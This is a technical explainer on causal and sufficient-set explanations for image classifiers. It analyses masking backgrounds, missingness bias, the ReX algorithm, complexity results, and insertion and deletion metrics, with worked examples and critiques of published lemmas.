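As with a full explanation, X = x must also be minimal and occur together with the outcome in at least one context in K.

In the model with coupled pixels, the first power switch has a goodness of (1, 1). If the four combinations of the switches are equally likely, the second has a goodness of (1/2, 1). Turning on either switch always makes the image active, but the second is a cause only when the first is off. If we counted only but-for causes, α would be 1/2 for both switches.

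For a photograph of a cat, X might be the pixels that show its head. β is the share of images that the classifier would label "cat" if we pasted the head onto them, so a large head would probably have a higher β than a small one. α depends on which images K contains. Chockler and Halpern suggest that α could be 0 if every image in K shows a whole cat, because the body might be enough for the label no matter how we changed the head. This is true if we count only but-for causes, but under their general definition the head could still have a positive α, because it might belong to a larger cause that includes the body.

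The third model shows that β can be high when α is low, even if no pixel affects another. The image can have any odd number of pixels from three upwards, but five are enough to illustrate the problem. Each pixel is 0 or 1, and the label depends on how many of the last four are 0:

- If one or three of them are 0, the label is 1.
- If two or four of them are 0, the label is 0.
- If none of them is 0, the label is the same as the first pixel.

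The first pixel is independent of the others and equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 90% of images, the number of 0s among the last four pixels is even. If the first pixel is 0, the label is 0 whenever that number is even, so the first pixel has a β of 0.9.

The last four pixels have eight patterns with an even number of 0s, and the first pixel matters only in 1111. In the other seven, changing the first pixel has no effect, while changing any one of the last four changes the label. Each of those four is a cause by itself, so the first pixel cannot belong to a larger minimal set with any of them. If all eight patterns are equally likely, as Chockler and Halpern implicitly assume, the first pixel's α is 1/8. With 2n pixels after the first, it is 1/2²ⁿ⁻¹.

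The β of 0.9 is also less impressive than it looks, because the label 0 is common anyway. The pattern 1111 has a probability of 0.9/8, or 0.1125, so when the first pixel is 1, the label is 0 with a probability of 0.9 − 0.1125 = 0.7875. The overall probability is the average of 0.9 and 0.7875, about 0.84, so setting the first pixel to 0 raises the probability of the label by only about six percentage points. The definition does not compare β with this base rate, so a high β may mostly reflect how common the label is, especially when the other label is rare.

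The image 00011, labelled 0, shows how α and β can differ on different pixels. The table applies when all patterns with an even number of 0s are equally likely, and all patterns with an odd number of 0s are equally likely.

| Pixels set to their values in 00011 | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| none | not applicable | 0.84 |
| first | 1/8 | 0.90 |
| second | 1 | 0.50 |
| last four | 1 | 1 |

The second pixel is a but-for cause in every image with the label 0, but setting it to 0 gives that label only half the time. This changes nothing in images where the pixel was already 0, and where it was 1, it switches the number of 0s between even and odd. Among images where the second pixel is already 0, 90% have the label 0. β measures the effect of setting the pixel, which can differ greatly from how often the pixel's value and the label occur together.

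The strict tests do give a consistent answer for this image, since the last four pixels form the only minimal sufficient set and each is a but-for cause. But an explanation that lists all but one of an image's pixels is hardly useful, and relaxing the tests is meant to avoid such lists. Chockler and Halpern admit that the example is "somewhat contrived", and they doubt that many interesting problems are of this kind when pixels are truly independent.

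### When are pixels independent?

The last four pixels in the parity example are correlated, because anyone who knows three of them can guess the fourth correctly 90% of the time. They are still causally independent, since repainting three of them leaves the fourth unchanged.

Chockler and Halpern doubt that pixels in real images are independent. If one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, for example, they expect the pixels below it to show an eye. They assume independence anyway because it makes explanations much easier to find, but they call for new methods that take causal structure into account.

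Chockler and colleagues instead defend independence as "an accurate depiction" of images. They argue that a classifier works on data, not on what the data represent, and that covering some pixels does not cause others to change. One of their datasets consists of photographs partly covered by random patches of colour. These are valid images, and the patches leave the uncovered pixels unchanged. The researchers make a possible exception for concept bottleneck models, which first identify human-chosen concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to select a label.

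The second paper makes the stronger case about image files. A cat's ear and eye appear together because they belong to the same cat, but painting over the ear does not remove the eye. A common cause can make pixels correlated without making one depend on another. The correlation still affects α and β, because it makes some combinations of pixels more likely than others. It is therefore reasonable to assume that pixels are causally independent when asking how the classifier would label an edited file, but as the coupled pixels show, that assumption may be wrong when asking what would have happened if the scene or the camera had been different.

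Beckers is mainly concerned with explanations that guide action in the world, and he argues in his 2022 paper that independence "rarely holds" there. In his example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and a deposit of 2,500 has savings of 25,000, which gives a total of 200,000, so the bank refuses the loan.

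If the savings stayed at 25,000, the applicant would need an income above 100,000. But a higher income would also increase the savings, so an income above 85,000 would be enough. If income had no effect on savings, the two figures would be the same. Neither figure is safe advice by itself. Someone told only to earn a little over 85,000 might spend some of their savings and be refused again. Beckers therefore proposes that an explanation should also list the variables that must be left alone, here the savings.

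He applies the same reasoning to sufficient explanations. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are enough for approval as long as the applicant doesn't change the savings, because they give savings of 40,000 and a score of 250,000. If the applicant spends 20,000, the score falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses the loan. Savings of 45,001 are enough whatever the income and deposit are.

Beckers has since worked with Chockler on a method that does treat pixels as independent. The method, presented in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), changes small regions of a medical image until a classifier switches its answer from healthy to diseased. It is meant to audit the classifier, not to predict how a disease would alter the image, so the changes do not have to be medically realistic. A change that looks nothing like disease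 but still switches the label reveals a weakness in the classifier.

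## Blanking out pixels: a three-pixel image and a ladybug photograph

Even if pixels are independent, a program that tests whether certain pixels are enough for a label has to fill the rest of the image with something, usually black. The choice of fill can determine which pixels pass the test, even in an image with only three pixels.

### Three pixels on eight backgrounds

Suppose a classifier returns the label 1 if pixel 1 is lit and either pixel 2 is dark or pixel 3 is lit. Of the eight possible images, only 100, 101 and 111 get this label. We want to explain the label of 111.

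Pixels 1 and 3 are but-for causes, because darkening either one (giving 011 or 110) changes the label. Darkening pixel 2 gives 101, which still has label 1. The only minimal sufficient set over all eight contexts is {1, 3}. The hitting-set duality requires this set to contain both but-for causes.

With masking, however, if we keep pixel 1 and paint the other two black, we get 100, which has the label 1. A completely black image has the label 0, so {1} is a minimal sufficient set, and it is the only one. Pixel 3 is therefore a but-for cause that belongs to no minimal sufficient set on a black background. Pixel 3 affects the label only while pixel 2 is lit, and the mask blackens pixel 2 too.

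Kelly and Chockler allow a separate stand-in value for each pixel, so the background doesn't have to be black and could even be another photograph. The table shows the results of pasting pixels from 111 onto each possible background.

| Background | Label of the background alone | Minimal sufficient set for 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 001 or 011 | 0 | {1} |
| 010 | 0 | {1, 3} |
| 110 | 0 | {3} |
| 100, 101 or 111 | 1 | the empty set |

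The same image and the same rule give four different answers. If the mask value is "lit", the background is 111 and masking changes nothing, so no pixels need to be shown. Chockler and colleagues accept this consequence. Under their definition, the empty set is the only explanation whenever a fully masked image already has the original label.

One can also require a set to be sufficient on several backgrounds at once. For this rule, 000 and 010 together are enough to single out {1, 3}. But choosing those two backgrounds requires knowing the rule, and people usually test a classifier because they don't know its rule.

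### Starting from the full image or the blank one

Both papers use the same causal model of masking. Each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel is shown in its original colour and 0 if it is masked. The output O is 1 if the partly masked image gets the photograph's original label and 0 if it gets any other label. This turns a classifier with a thousand labels into one with two, such as "ladybug" and "anything else".

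The two tests start from opposite ends:

- The sufficiency test starts from the blank image, in which every pixel is masked, and reveals the pixels in the set. The set passes if O is then 1.
- The but-for test starts from the full image and masks the pixels in the set. The set passes if O is then 0.

Each test takes a single run of the classifier. One run is enough for the but-for test if the only contexts are partial coverings of the photograph. Removing the label requires changing every member of a minimal but-for set, since otherwise a smaller set would also remove it, so the test only needs to mask all the members together. The masked sufficiency test, however, tries only one of the many possible settings of the other pixels.

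Because both tests start from one image and check whether a change alters O, a sufficient set for one image is a but-for set for the other. Chockler and colleagues prove this in their Lemma A.2. A set of pixels is a minimal sufficient set for the photograph's label exactly when the masking of those pixels is an actual cause of the blank image's lack of that label. They assume that the blank image has a different label from the photograph. The proof goes through Halpern's three conditions for an actual cause:

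1. AC1 requires the cause and the outcome to have occurred. In the blank image, every pixel in the set is masked, and O is 0 by assumption.
2. AC2 requires some change to the set to undo the outcome. The only possible change to a masked pixel is to reveal it. As the pixels are independent, holding others at their actual values adds nothing. If revealing the set makes O equal to 1, the set passes both AC2 and the masked sufficiency test.
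3. AC3 requires that no smaller part of the set would do, which is the same as minimality in the sufficiency test. It also rules out cases where revealing only some of the pixels would undo the outcome.

In the three-pixel example, showing pixel 1 on a black background is enough for the label 1. Pixel 1 being dark is a but-for cause of the label 0 for the black image 000.

The same argument applies to scores. Chockler and colleagues define a pixel's "sufficient responsibility" in the same way as the sufficient score in the voting examples. They show that it equals the pixel's ordinary degree of responsibility for the blank image not having the label.

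These results depend on which image counts as the actual one. Kelly and Chockler state in Lemma 4.7 that contrastive explanations, masked sufficient sets and actual causes are all equivalent. This is true if the blank image is the actual one, since the lemma then repeats Lemma A.2, but false if the photograph is. For 111, the minimal but-for sets are {1} and {3}, but the only minimal sufficient set on black is {1}. The difference is greater in the earlier image where any one of three lit pixels is enough for the label. The only minimal but-for set for that image contains all three pixels, while each minimal sufficient set contains one.

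Their proof combines the two starting points. It takes O = 1 as the outcome to be explained, which is true of the photograph, but uses the sufficiency test, which starts from the blank image. In one figure, they use "contrastive" in the usual way, for a set that is necessary for the label.

### When showing more removes the label

In a monotone classifier, revealing more of the original image never removes the original label. If the classifier gives that label when only a certain set of pixels is visible and the rest are black, it also gives it for every partial covering that leaves the set visible, so we don't need to test those coverings separately.

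Kelly and Chockler prove that, for monotone classifiers, every sufficient set shares a pixel with every but-for set. Suppose S yields the label when shown alone, masking T removes the label, and S and T share no pixels. Masking T then leaves all of S visible, perhaps along with other pixels. Since the classifier is monotone, it must still give this image the label, which contradicts the assumption about T.

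The three-pixel rule is not monotone. Showing pixel 1 gives the label 1, adding pixel 2 removes it, and adding pixel 3 restores it. Kelly and Chockler found the same sequence in a real photograph. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels a small set of the photograph's pixels on a blank background "ladybug". Adding a few more of its pixels changes the label to "adolescent newt (eft)", and showing the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug", with a confidence of 0.46. The number of added pixels is 10 according to a caption and 20 according to the main text. Either number is less than 0.05% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, the usual input size for this classifier.

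This photograph also has a sufficient set and a but-for set with no pixel in common. The pixels that are still masked in the "newt" image form a but-for set, because masking them in the full photograph changes "ladybug" to "newt". The "newt" image shows the whole sufficient set, so none of the masked pixels belongs to it. Pixel 3 has the same role in the three-pixel image 110.

Such reversals are not surprising when there are many possible labels, because the added pixels may support another label more strongly than the original one. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give an example with a vision transformer, a classifier that divides an image into square patches. LIME selected patches that were enough for the label "loggerhead sea turtle", but adding three more patches changed the label to "coral reef".

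Jin and colleagues propose a measure that lies between testing one covering and testing them all. The *stability rate* of a set is the share of cases in which the label stays the same, taken over all the ways to reveal up to r more patches. If the rate is 1 when r equals the number of hidden patches, the set is sufficient in every partial covering.

They estimate the rate by random sampling, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the image. By their formula, 185 samples give an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence. In their image experiments, they kept 49 of 196 patches visible, which leaves 2¹⁴⁷ possible coverings of the rest, too many to check. The patches that LIME and SHAP selected had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and random patches had the lowest.

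However, sampling can miss rare exceptions. If 299 random additions all leave the label unchanged, we can be 95% confident only that at most 1% of the possible additions would change it. Adding the few pixels that change the label from ladybug to newt could easily be among that 1% of additions.

### Larger sets for stronger guarantees

A set that is sufficient in every context is also sufficient on the blank background, though a smaller subset may be enough there. So every minimal sufficient set over all contexts contains a minimal sufficient set for the blank background, as {1, 3} contains {1}.

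Lemma 4.2 in Kelly and Chockler reverses this relation. It states that every set of the first kind lies inside one of the second kind, but {1, 3} does not lie inside {1}. They argue that minimality is stricter when there are more contexts, and wrongly conclude that the sets must be smaller. A set has to contain at least as much to work in more contexts. They say that several later results rely on this lemma, but their proofs of those results don't use it, so the error has little effect.

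The distinction affects how to read their experiments. They prove that causal explanations are equivalent to abductive explanations, but only for sets that are sufficient in all possible contexts. At each step, their algorithm checks two images, one showing only the chosen pixels and one masking only those pixels. The sets it finds therefore lack the guarantee of an abductive explanation, and the ladybug photograph shows that a few more pixels can be enough for this to matter.

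Minimality is also harder to check when a classifier is not monotone. A set of k pixels has 2ᵏ − 1 smaller parts, and any of them might yield the label even if slightly larger parts do not. For a monotone classifier, k runs are enough, because if the label disappears each time we leave out one pixel, no smaller part can yield it either.

The choice of contexts also affects how hard it is to find a smallest sufficient set. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that this problem is NP-complete for neural networks when a fixed stand-in replaces the blanked-out pixels. If the set must work for every nearby image, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder.

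### How black patches affect the label

A classifier may treat a black patch as part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches in photographs and found that ResNet-50 increasingly chose a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled one photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Once a quarter of an image was black, the labels usually had little to do with the original one, even when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first.

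This distorts both tests. In the but-for test, a region can seem necessary because the black squares changed the label, even if the region's original content did not matter. In the sufficiency test, the visible pixels have to outweigh the black area's effect on the label. If the photograph shows a real crossword puzzle, the mask might even help produce the label.

The colour of the mask matters too. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight mask colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. Rankings made with two different colours agreed little more than random rankings would.

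Vision transformers can avoid stand-ins because patches can be left out of their input altogether. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small transformer kept its original label much longer as patches were removed. When the label did change, the new one was usually related, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out also reduced the problem. But a retrained network is a different classifier, and a set sufficient for it may not be sufficient for the original.

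The bias can be especially misleading in medicine. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across the paper's scans, masking made the "healthy" label more common overall.

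They correct this without retraining the classifier. They multiply its output scores by a matrix and add a constant to each score, choosing both so that masked scans get the same labels as the unmasked originals. This often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesigning the classifier did. However, their measure of bias only compares how often each label occurs with and without masking, so a program that assigned labels at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score. The correction also made the classifier more accurate on masked inputs, which is better evidence that it works. As with retraining, though, any explanation then applies to the corrected classifier.

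Whether the change to "healthy" is an error in the test depends on the question being asked. The scan with black patches is a counterexample to the claim that the visible tumour guarantees the label whatever the rest of the file contains. But it may be irrelevant to what the classifier relies on in ordinary scans, because those don't have black squares across the brain.

### Filling the gap with something realistic

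Another approach is to replace masked pixels with plausible content. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared six kinds of filling: the average colour, a blurred copy, random colours, the average of nearby pixels, and the output of two neural networks that paint in missing regions. They started from two searches that earlier researchers had proposed, one for the smallest region that supports the label when pasted into a stand-in image, and one for the smallest region that weakens the label when replaced. The first corresponds to the sufficiency test and the second to the but-for test, except that both searches use the classifier's score instead of its label.

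Chang and colleagues compared the two searches using two of the fillings, the average colour and one of the neural networks. The second search highlighted more scattered spots than the first. They suspect this is because many small changes could favour one of the 999 other labels. They therefore used only the first search to compare all six fillings, and found that it highlighted different parts of the same photographs depending on the filling. The highlighted areas included more scattered spots with the average colour, blurring or random colours, and were concentrated on the object with the other three fillings.

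They measured the quality of a result by how much of it lay outside a box around the object. This favours results that match what people would expect, but a classifier may really have used the background. Filling a blanked-out region realistically can also hide its importance. If the network paints a bird's missing beak back in, the original beak will seem unnecessary.

Bassan and colleagues used three existing tools to find sufficient sets of pixels in small images of handwritten digits, then tested the same sets with three kinds of stand-in for the other pixels. The table shows how often each tool's sets preserved the label. For "nearby values", a program searched for a change to the other pixels that would alter the label, but it could change each pixel only slightly.

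| Tool | Average share of image in the set | Nearby values | Random values | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |

In the first of these tests, the program looks for the worst possible case, but only among changes so small that most of the digit remains visible. Setting the other pixels to zero is harsher because it erases every stroke outside the set, and most of the sets then fail. Larger sets do not necessarily help, since gradient search keeps 40% of the image and still fails five times out of six.

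Bassan and colleagues also trained networks to produce a sufficient set along with each label. The sets covered 23.7% of the image on average when the pixels outside them were replaced with zeros, compared with 1.4% for nearby values and 0.65% for random ones. They suggest that zeros led to larger sets because an image filled with zeros is less like the network's usual inputs. However, they trained a separate network for each type of replacement, so the sizes come from different classifiers.

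Chockler and colleagues prefer testing a set of pixels against a single background to requiring that it work for all values of the other pixels. They argue that the stricter requirement gives less intuitive explanations of images, and cite the results of Anchors as evidence. This may be a good reason to use the simpler test, but the resulting explanation should then specify the background. One run of the classifier can confirm that a set of pixels is enough for "ladybug" on black, but leaving out the background makes the claim much stronger.

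### Sets that are both sufficient and necessary

Kelly and Chockler combine the two tests in what they call a complete explanation. A *complete set* yields the label when shown alone and removes the label when masked, and no smaller part of it does both. In the image where any one of three lit pixels is enough, the only complete set contains all three pixels, because masking fewer would leave the label in place. In an 8–3 vote with a quota of six, any six supporters form a complete set, because passing the motion takes six votes and switching those six would defeat it.

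Masking the pixels in a complete set removes the label, but masking pixels outside the set may remove it too. Under the rule from the start of this section, {1} is a complete set for 111 on a black background, because 100 has the label 1 and 011 has the label 0. Pixel 3 is also a but-for cause, although it is outside this set.

A complete set is guaranteed to exist only if the blank image has a different label from the original. Kelly and Chockler state that one always exists, since the whole image would pass both tests if nothing smaller did. But if the mask value for 111 is "lit", masking never changes the label, so there is no complete set.

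To find these sets, they used ReX, a tool that ranks pixels by their estimated importance. They revealed pixels on a blank image in order of rank and masked the same pixels in the photograph. They stopped when the classifier gave the original label to the partly revealed image and no longer gave it to the masked photograph. The resulting sets pass both tests but may not be minimal.

They applied the method to ResNet50, MobileNet and a small transformer called Swin_t. The photographs came from three standard collections, including about 4,000 from ImageNet. They set masked pixels to 0. The method took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and MobileNet, and about 16 for Swin_t.

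### The label that remains

After the complete set is masked, the rest of the photograph has a label of its own. Kelly and Chockler give several examples:

- A ladybug becomes a "leaf beetle".
- A washbasin becomes a "toilet seat".
- A colobus monkey becomes a "guenon", another kind of monkey.
- An image that MobileNet wrongly labels "ox" becomes a "moped".

These labels provide more information than the but-for test, which only checks whether the original label disappears. For the colobus monkey, the masked pixels are mainly around the muzzle, so Kelly and Chockler conclude that ResNet50 uses the muzzle to distinguish this species. The rest of the image was enough for the classifier to identify a monkey.

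The mask could also influence the new label, as when ResNet-50 labeled partly blackened photographs as crossword puzzles. But most of the new labels were fairly close to the original in ImageNet's hierarchy, which suggests that the visible pixels still mattered. The distances would be easier to interpret alongside the average distance between two random labels.

### From 4% of the image to 53%

A sufficient set of pixels can yield the right label with very little confidence. ResNet50 labels the washbasin photograph correctly with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence is only 0.04 on the sufficient set alone. This can still be the highest score because there are a thousand labels.

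Kelly and Chockler therefore require a minimum confidence of δ (delta) times the original image's. If δ is 0.5, the set must reach at least half the original confidence. Their definition applies the same minimum to the image that remains after masking, but their algorithm does not check this. In the "ox" example, the original confidence was 0.292 and the "moped" label had only 0.133, which would fail even with δ at 0.5.

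They also look for sets of pixels that restore the original confidence, by default to four decimal places. They build these sets by adding what they call adjustment pixels to a complete set. The complete set for the washbasin had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole photograph's. Adding the adjustment pixels lowered it to 0.6, even though the classifier also labels those pixels "washbasin" on their own. The final set covered 82% of the image.

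The researchers repeated the searches with pixel rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM, a tool that uses a network's internal layers. The table gives the average size of the sets as a share of the image.

| Tool that ranked the pixels | Sufficient sets | Sets that restore the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% for ResNet50, 61% for Swin_t | 59% |

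The size of the sufficient set varies greatly between tools, so it partly reflects how well each tool ranks the pixels. A better ranking than Grad-CAM's might give a much smaller set, so its result doesn't show that Swin_t needs 61% of the image. The 4% from ReX is an estimate for a background of zeros, and a guarantee over more contexts could require more pixels.

The sets that restore the original confidence are much larger and more similar in size. This fits the earlier observation that far more inputs are but-for causes of an exact score than of a label. The algorithm adds pixels in a fixed order until the confidence matches, and a different order could need fewer pixels, so 53% is not necessarily the minimum. The sizes vary widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 28% of the image for ReX.

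Kelly and colleagues later used complete sets in a method they developed for altering medical images. The method shifts pixels towards values taken from an image that the classifier labelled diseased, and they tried it with values from sufficient sets and from complete sets. When only small changes counted as a success, complete sets worked better on both brain scans and photographs of skin. This may be because complete sets are usually larger and so provide a wider range of values to copy.

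## A starfish photograph with four sufficient regions

Chockler and colleagues describe a photograph of a starfish in which four separate regions each yield the label "starfish" when the rest of the image is masked. On this photograph, a real network therefore behaves much like the small classifier for which any one of three lit pixels is enough. Masking one region leaves the other three visible, so we would expect the label to stay, although the ladybug image whose label changed to "newt" shows that real networks don't always behave this way. If the label stays, no single region is necessary for it, and changing the label requires masking pixels in all four.

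The researchers found these regions with ReX, their tool for ranking pixels. They published the final version of the method in June 2026.

### How ReX finds a sufficient region

ReX first gives every pixel a score and then uses the scores to build a set of pixels that yields the label. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on the 15 combinations that leave at least one rectangle visible. One of these is the whole image, whose label is already known, so 14 runs are enough.
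3. Score each rectangle by how few rectangles it takes, including this one, to get the label. A rectangle that is enough by itself scores 1. If two are needed, each scores 1/2.
4. Take the smallest combination that gave the right label and split its rectangles into four again. If it contains two rectangles, keep one fully visible while refining the other, and then swap them.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same score. Divide each rectangle's score equally among its pixels.
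6. Do this 20 times, starting from a new random split each time, and average the scores.
7. Starting from a blank image, reveal the pixels from the highest score to the lowest until the original label returns.

Each of the 20 rounds follows only one combination at each stage, but different rounds can lead to different parts of the image. The averaged map can therefore have several peaks, and for the starfish it has four. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, the map is crude after one round, but further rounds reveal a peak on either side of the person. The rear tyre is enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre seems to be enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

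The final set always yields the label on the chosen background, because ReX checks this by running the classifier. The set is only approximately minimal, because the scores depend on where the random splits fall and ReX ignores most of the combinations that worked. ReX also relies on the assumption that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles, which can fail in principle, though the researchers say they do not see this in practice. Step 7 only adds pixels, so a pixel that becomes redundant later stays in the set.

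Chockler and colleagues say that the sets are very close to minimal on real images, citing an average size of 3% to 5% of the image. But a small set can still contain redundant pixels, and these averages hold for only two of the three networks they tested. For the third, a vision transformer, the average was 14% to 22%, depending on the collection of photographs.

For step 3, the paper's definition also uses the sufficient score from the voting examples, but its formula gives the but-for score, because it counts the other rectangles to mask before the label depends on a given rectangle. The two scores can rank rectangles differently. If the label appears when rectangle C is visible or when A and B both are, C has a sufficient score of 1 and A and B each have 1/2, but all three have a but-for score of 1/2.

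### Why exact answers are out of reach

A set covering 3.3% of a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 1,700 pixels. Proving that it is minimal might require testing every smaller subset, and the number of these has about 500 digits.

There is probably no general shortcut, because Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient set on a fixed background is *co-NP-complete*. A problem is in the class co-NP if a "no" answer can be confirmed quickly with the right evidence. Here the evidence is a smaller set that also yields the label, which takes one run to confirm. The complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a fast method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

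The proof turns a question about logic into a question about pixels. Take any logical formula and let each of its variables be a pixel, which is true when visible and false when masked. Then build a classifier that returns 1 if exactly one of these statements holds:

- The formula is true.
- All the pixels are visible.

If the formula can never be true, only the complete image gets the label 1, so the set of all pixels is a minimal sufficient set. If some combination of visible pixels makes the formula true, either that combination is a smaller sufficient set, or it is the complete image, which then gets the label 0. In both cases the set of all pixels is not a minimal sufficient set. A fast way to check minimal sufficient sets would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether a formula can ever be true, which is a standard hard problem.

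The result assumes that the classifier is quick to run. This is reasonable for image networks, since ReX runs the network many times and still takes only about six seconds per image. The difficulty comes from the number of runs, so it disappears for monotone classifiers, which need far fewer.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), by three of the same researchers, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, placed the problem in a harder class, DP, whose problems combine an NP question with a co-NP question. The newer proof corrects this. On a fixed background, a single run of the classifier shows whether the set yields the label, so only minimality is hard to check.

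If a set must guarantee the label for all possible inputs, as in logic-based explanations, sufficiency becomes hard to check. A neural network can represent any logical formula, so checking that it always returns 0 can be as hard as checking that a formula is never true. Minimality then adds less difficulty than it does on a fixed background, because adding pixels to a set that is sufficient for all inputs never makes it insufficient. It is therefore enough to leave out each pixel in turn and test the rest, though each test is a hard sufficiency check.

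Bassan and colleagues' results on finding a smallest sufficient set show a similar gap between a fixed stand-in and all nearby images. Even on a fixed background, though, exact answers are infeasible to compute for photographs.

Listing every minimal sufficient set can be impossible because there are so many. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening show that the largest number of such sets for n pixels is the number of ways to choose half of the pixels, rounding down if n is odd. For 11 inputs this is 462, the number of minimal sufficient sets in the unanimous 11-person vote with a quota of 6. For an image divided into 49 patches, it is about 63 trillion.

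### Insertion and deletion curves

Since nobody can compare a tool's output with the exact answer, researchers often judge the ranking of the pixels instead. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two curves for this, named after what happens to the pixels:

- The *insertion curve* starts from a blank or blurred image. It shows how the classifier's confidence in the original label changes as pixels are revealed, most important first.
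- The *deletion curve* starts from the full photograph and shows how the confidence changes as the same pixels are masked in the same order.

The score is the area under the curve. A good ranking should have a high insertion score, because the label appears early, and a low deletion score, because the label disappears early.

Each point on the insertion curve tests whether the highest-ranked pixels are sufficient for the label, and each point on the deletion curve tests whether the same pixels are a but-for cause of it. Both tests use the classifier's confidence instead of a yes or no, and the area under each curve averages the results over sets of pixels of every size. Petsiuk and colleagues justify deletion with but-for reasoning, since they expect removing the cause to change the classifier's decision. This reasoning fails when the label is overdetermined, as it is for the starfish.

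They also replace hidden pixels differently for the two curves. For insertion they start from a blurred image, because sharp edges on a plain background can mislead the classifier, which might label an oval patch "balloon". For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) uses the same pair of tests, defining a "smallest sufficient region" and a "smallest destroying region". In its photograph of a seal, parts of the face and whiskers were enough for over 90% confidence, but preventing a confident classification required removing a much larger region. The paper looks for one region that does well on both tests, as Kelly and Chockler later did with complete sets.

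### Nine tools on the same photographs

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools. Grad-CAM and LRP use the network's internal layers. IG, NoiseTunnel and GradientShap use its gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel. The remaining tools only run the classifier on altered images. The table gives average results for ResNet50 on photographs from ImageNet. The researchers divided each curve by the classifier's confidence on the full photograph, so an insertion score can exceed 1 if parts of the image produce more confidence than the whole.

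| Tool | Average size of the sufficient set | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| LRP | 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GradientShap | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| IG | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| KernelShap | 66.9% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

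ReX has the smallest sets and the best insertion score, but ranks sixth on deletion. GradientShap has the best deletion score, although its sets cover almost nine times as much of the image as ReX's. The other tools do not produce sufficient sets, so the researchers applied step 7 of ReX to each tool's ranking. Rankings score well on both set size and insertion if they quickly produce the label, which is what ReX's scores are designed to do.

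ReX's advantage in insertion did not hold on the vision transformer, where LIME scored higher on all four collections of photographs, although ReX's sets were still smaller.

### Does deletion measure the image or the explanation?

Chockler and colleagues use two photographs to argue that a low deletion score reflects the model and the type of image, not the quality of the explanation. The starfish photograph has an insertion score of 0.97, which suggests a good ranking, but a deletion score of 0.32, which suggests a poor one. They attribute this conflict to the photograph's four sufficient regions, because deleting all four takes a long time. The other photograph, of a bison, has only one important region and a deletion score of 0.10.

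Chockler and colleagues are right that the image limits how low the deletion score can go. In an 8–3 vote with a quota of six, nobody can reverse the result by switching fewer than three votes, however well they rank the voters. Similarly, under any ranking, the label "starfish" remains until every sufficient region has been damaged. But the image also limits the insertion score, because the label cannot appear until a complete sufficient set has been revealed, and Chockler and colleagues still accept insertion as a measure of quality.

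The deletion score must also depend on the ranking. The nine tools ranked pixels in the same photographs for the same network, so the number of sufficient regions cannot explain why their average scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.41. The starfish's score is close to ReX's average of 0.34, so the bison is the more unusual photograph. A better test of the claim would compare deletion scores with the number of sufficient regions over many images.

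A ranking can do well on one curve and badly on the other. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and a classifier returns "starfish" whenever at least one of four five-pixel regions is completely visible. We can rank the 20 pixels in these regions one region at a time, or take one pixel from each region in turn.

| Order of the pixels | Pixels revealed when the label appears | Pixels masked when the label disappears | Insertion | Deletion |
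|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region after another | 5 | 16 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| One pixel from each region in turn | 17 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

Both orders rank the right 20 pixels first. The first five pixels must come from the same region to produce the label as early as possible, but the first four must come from different regions to remove it as early as possible, so no single order can do both. This may partly explain why ReX does better than GradientShap on insertion and worse on deletion.

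A low deletion score can also be a side effect of the masking, which favours Chockler and colleagues. A tool that ranked pixels at random would have about equal insertion and deletion scores, because revealing a random half of the image leaves the same kind of picture as masking a random half. KernelShap's scores are almost equal on all three networks, so its rankings may be little better than random. Yet its deletion score on ResNet50 is better than those of ReX, LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM, probably because masking scattered pixels damages every region at once and produces an image unlike those the network was trained on.

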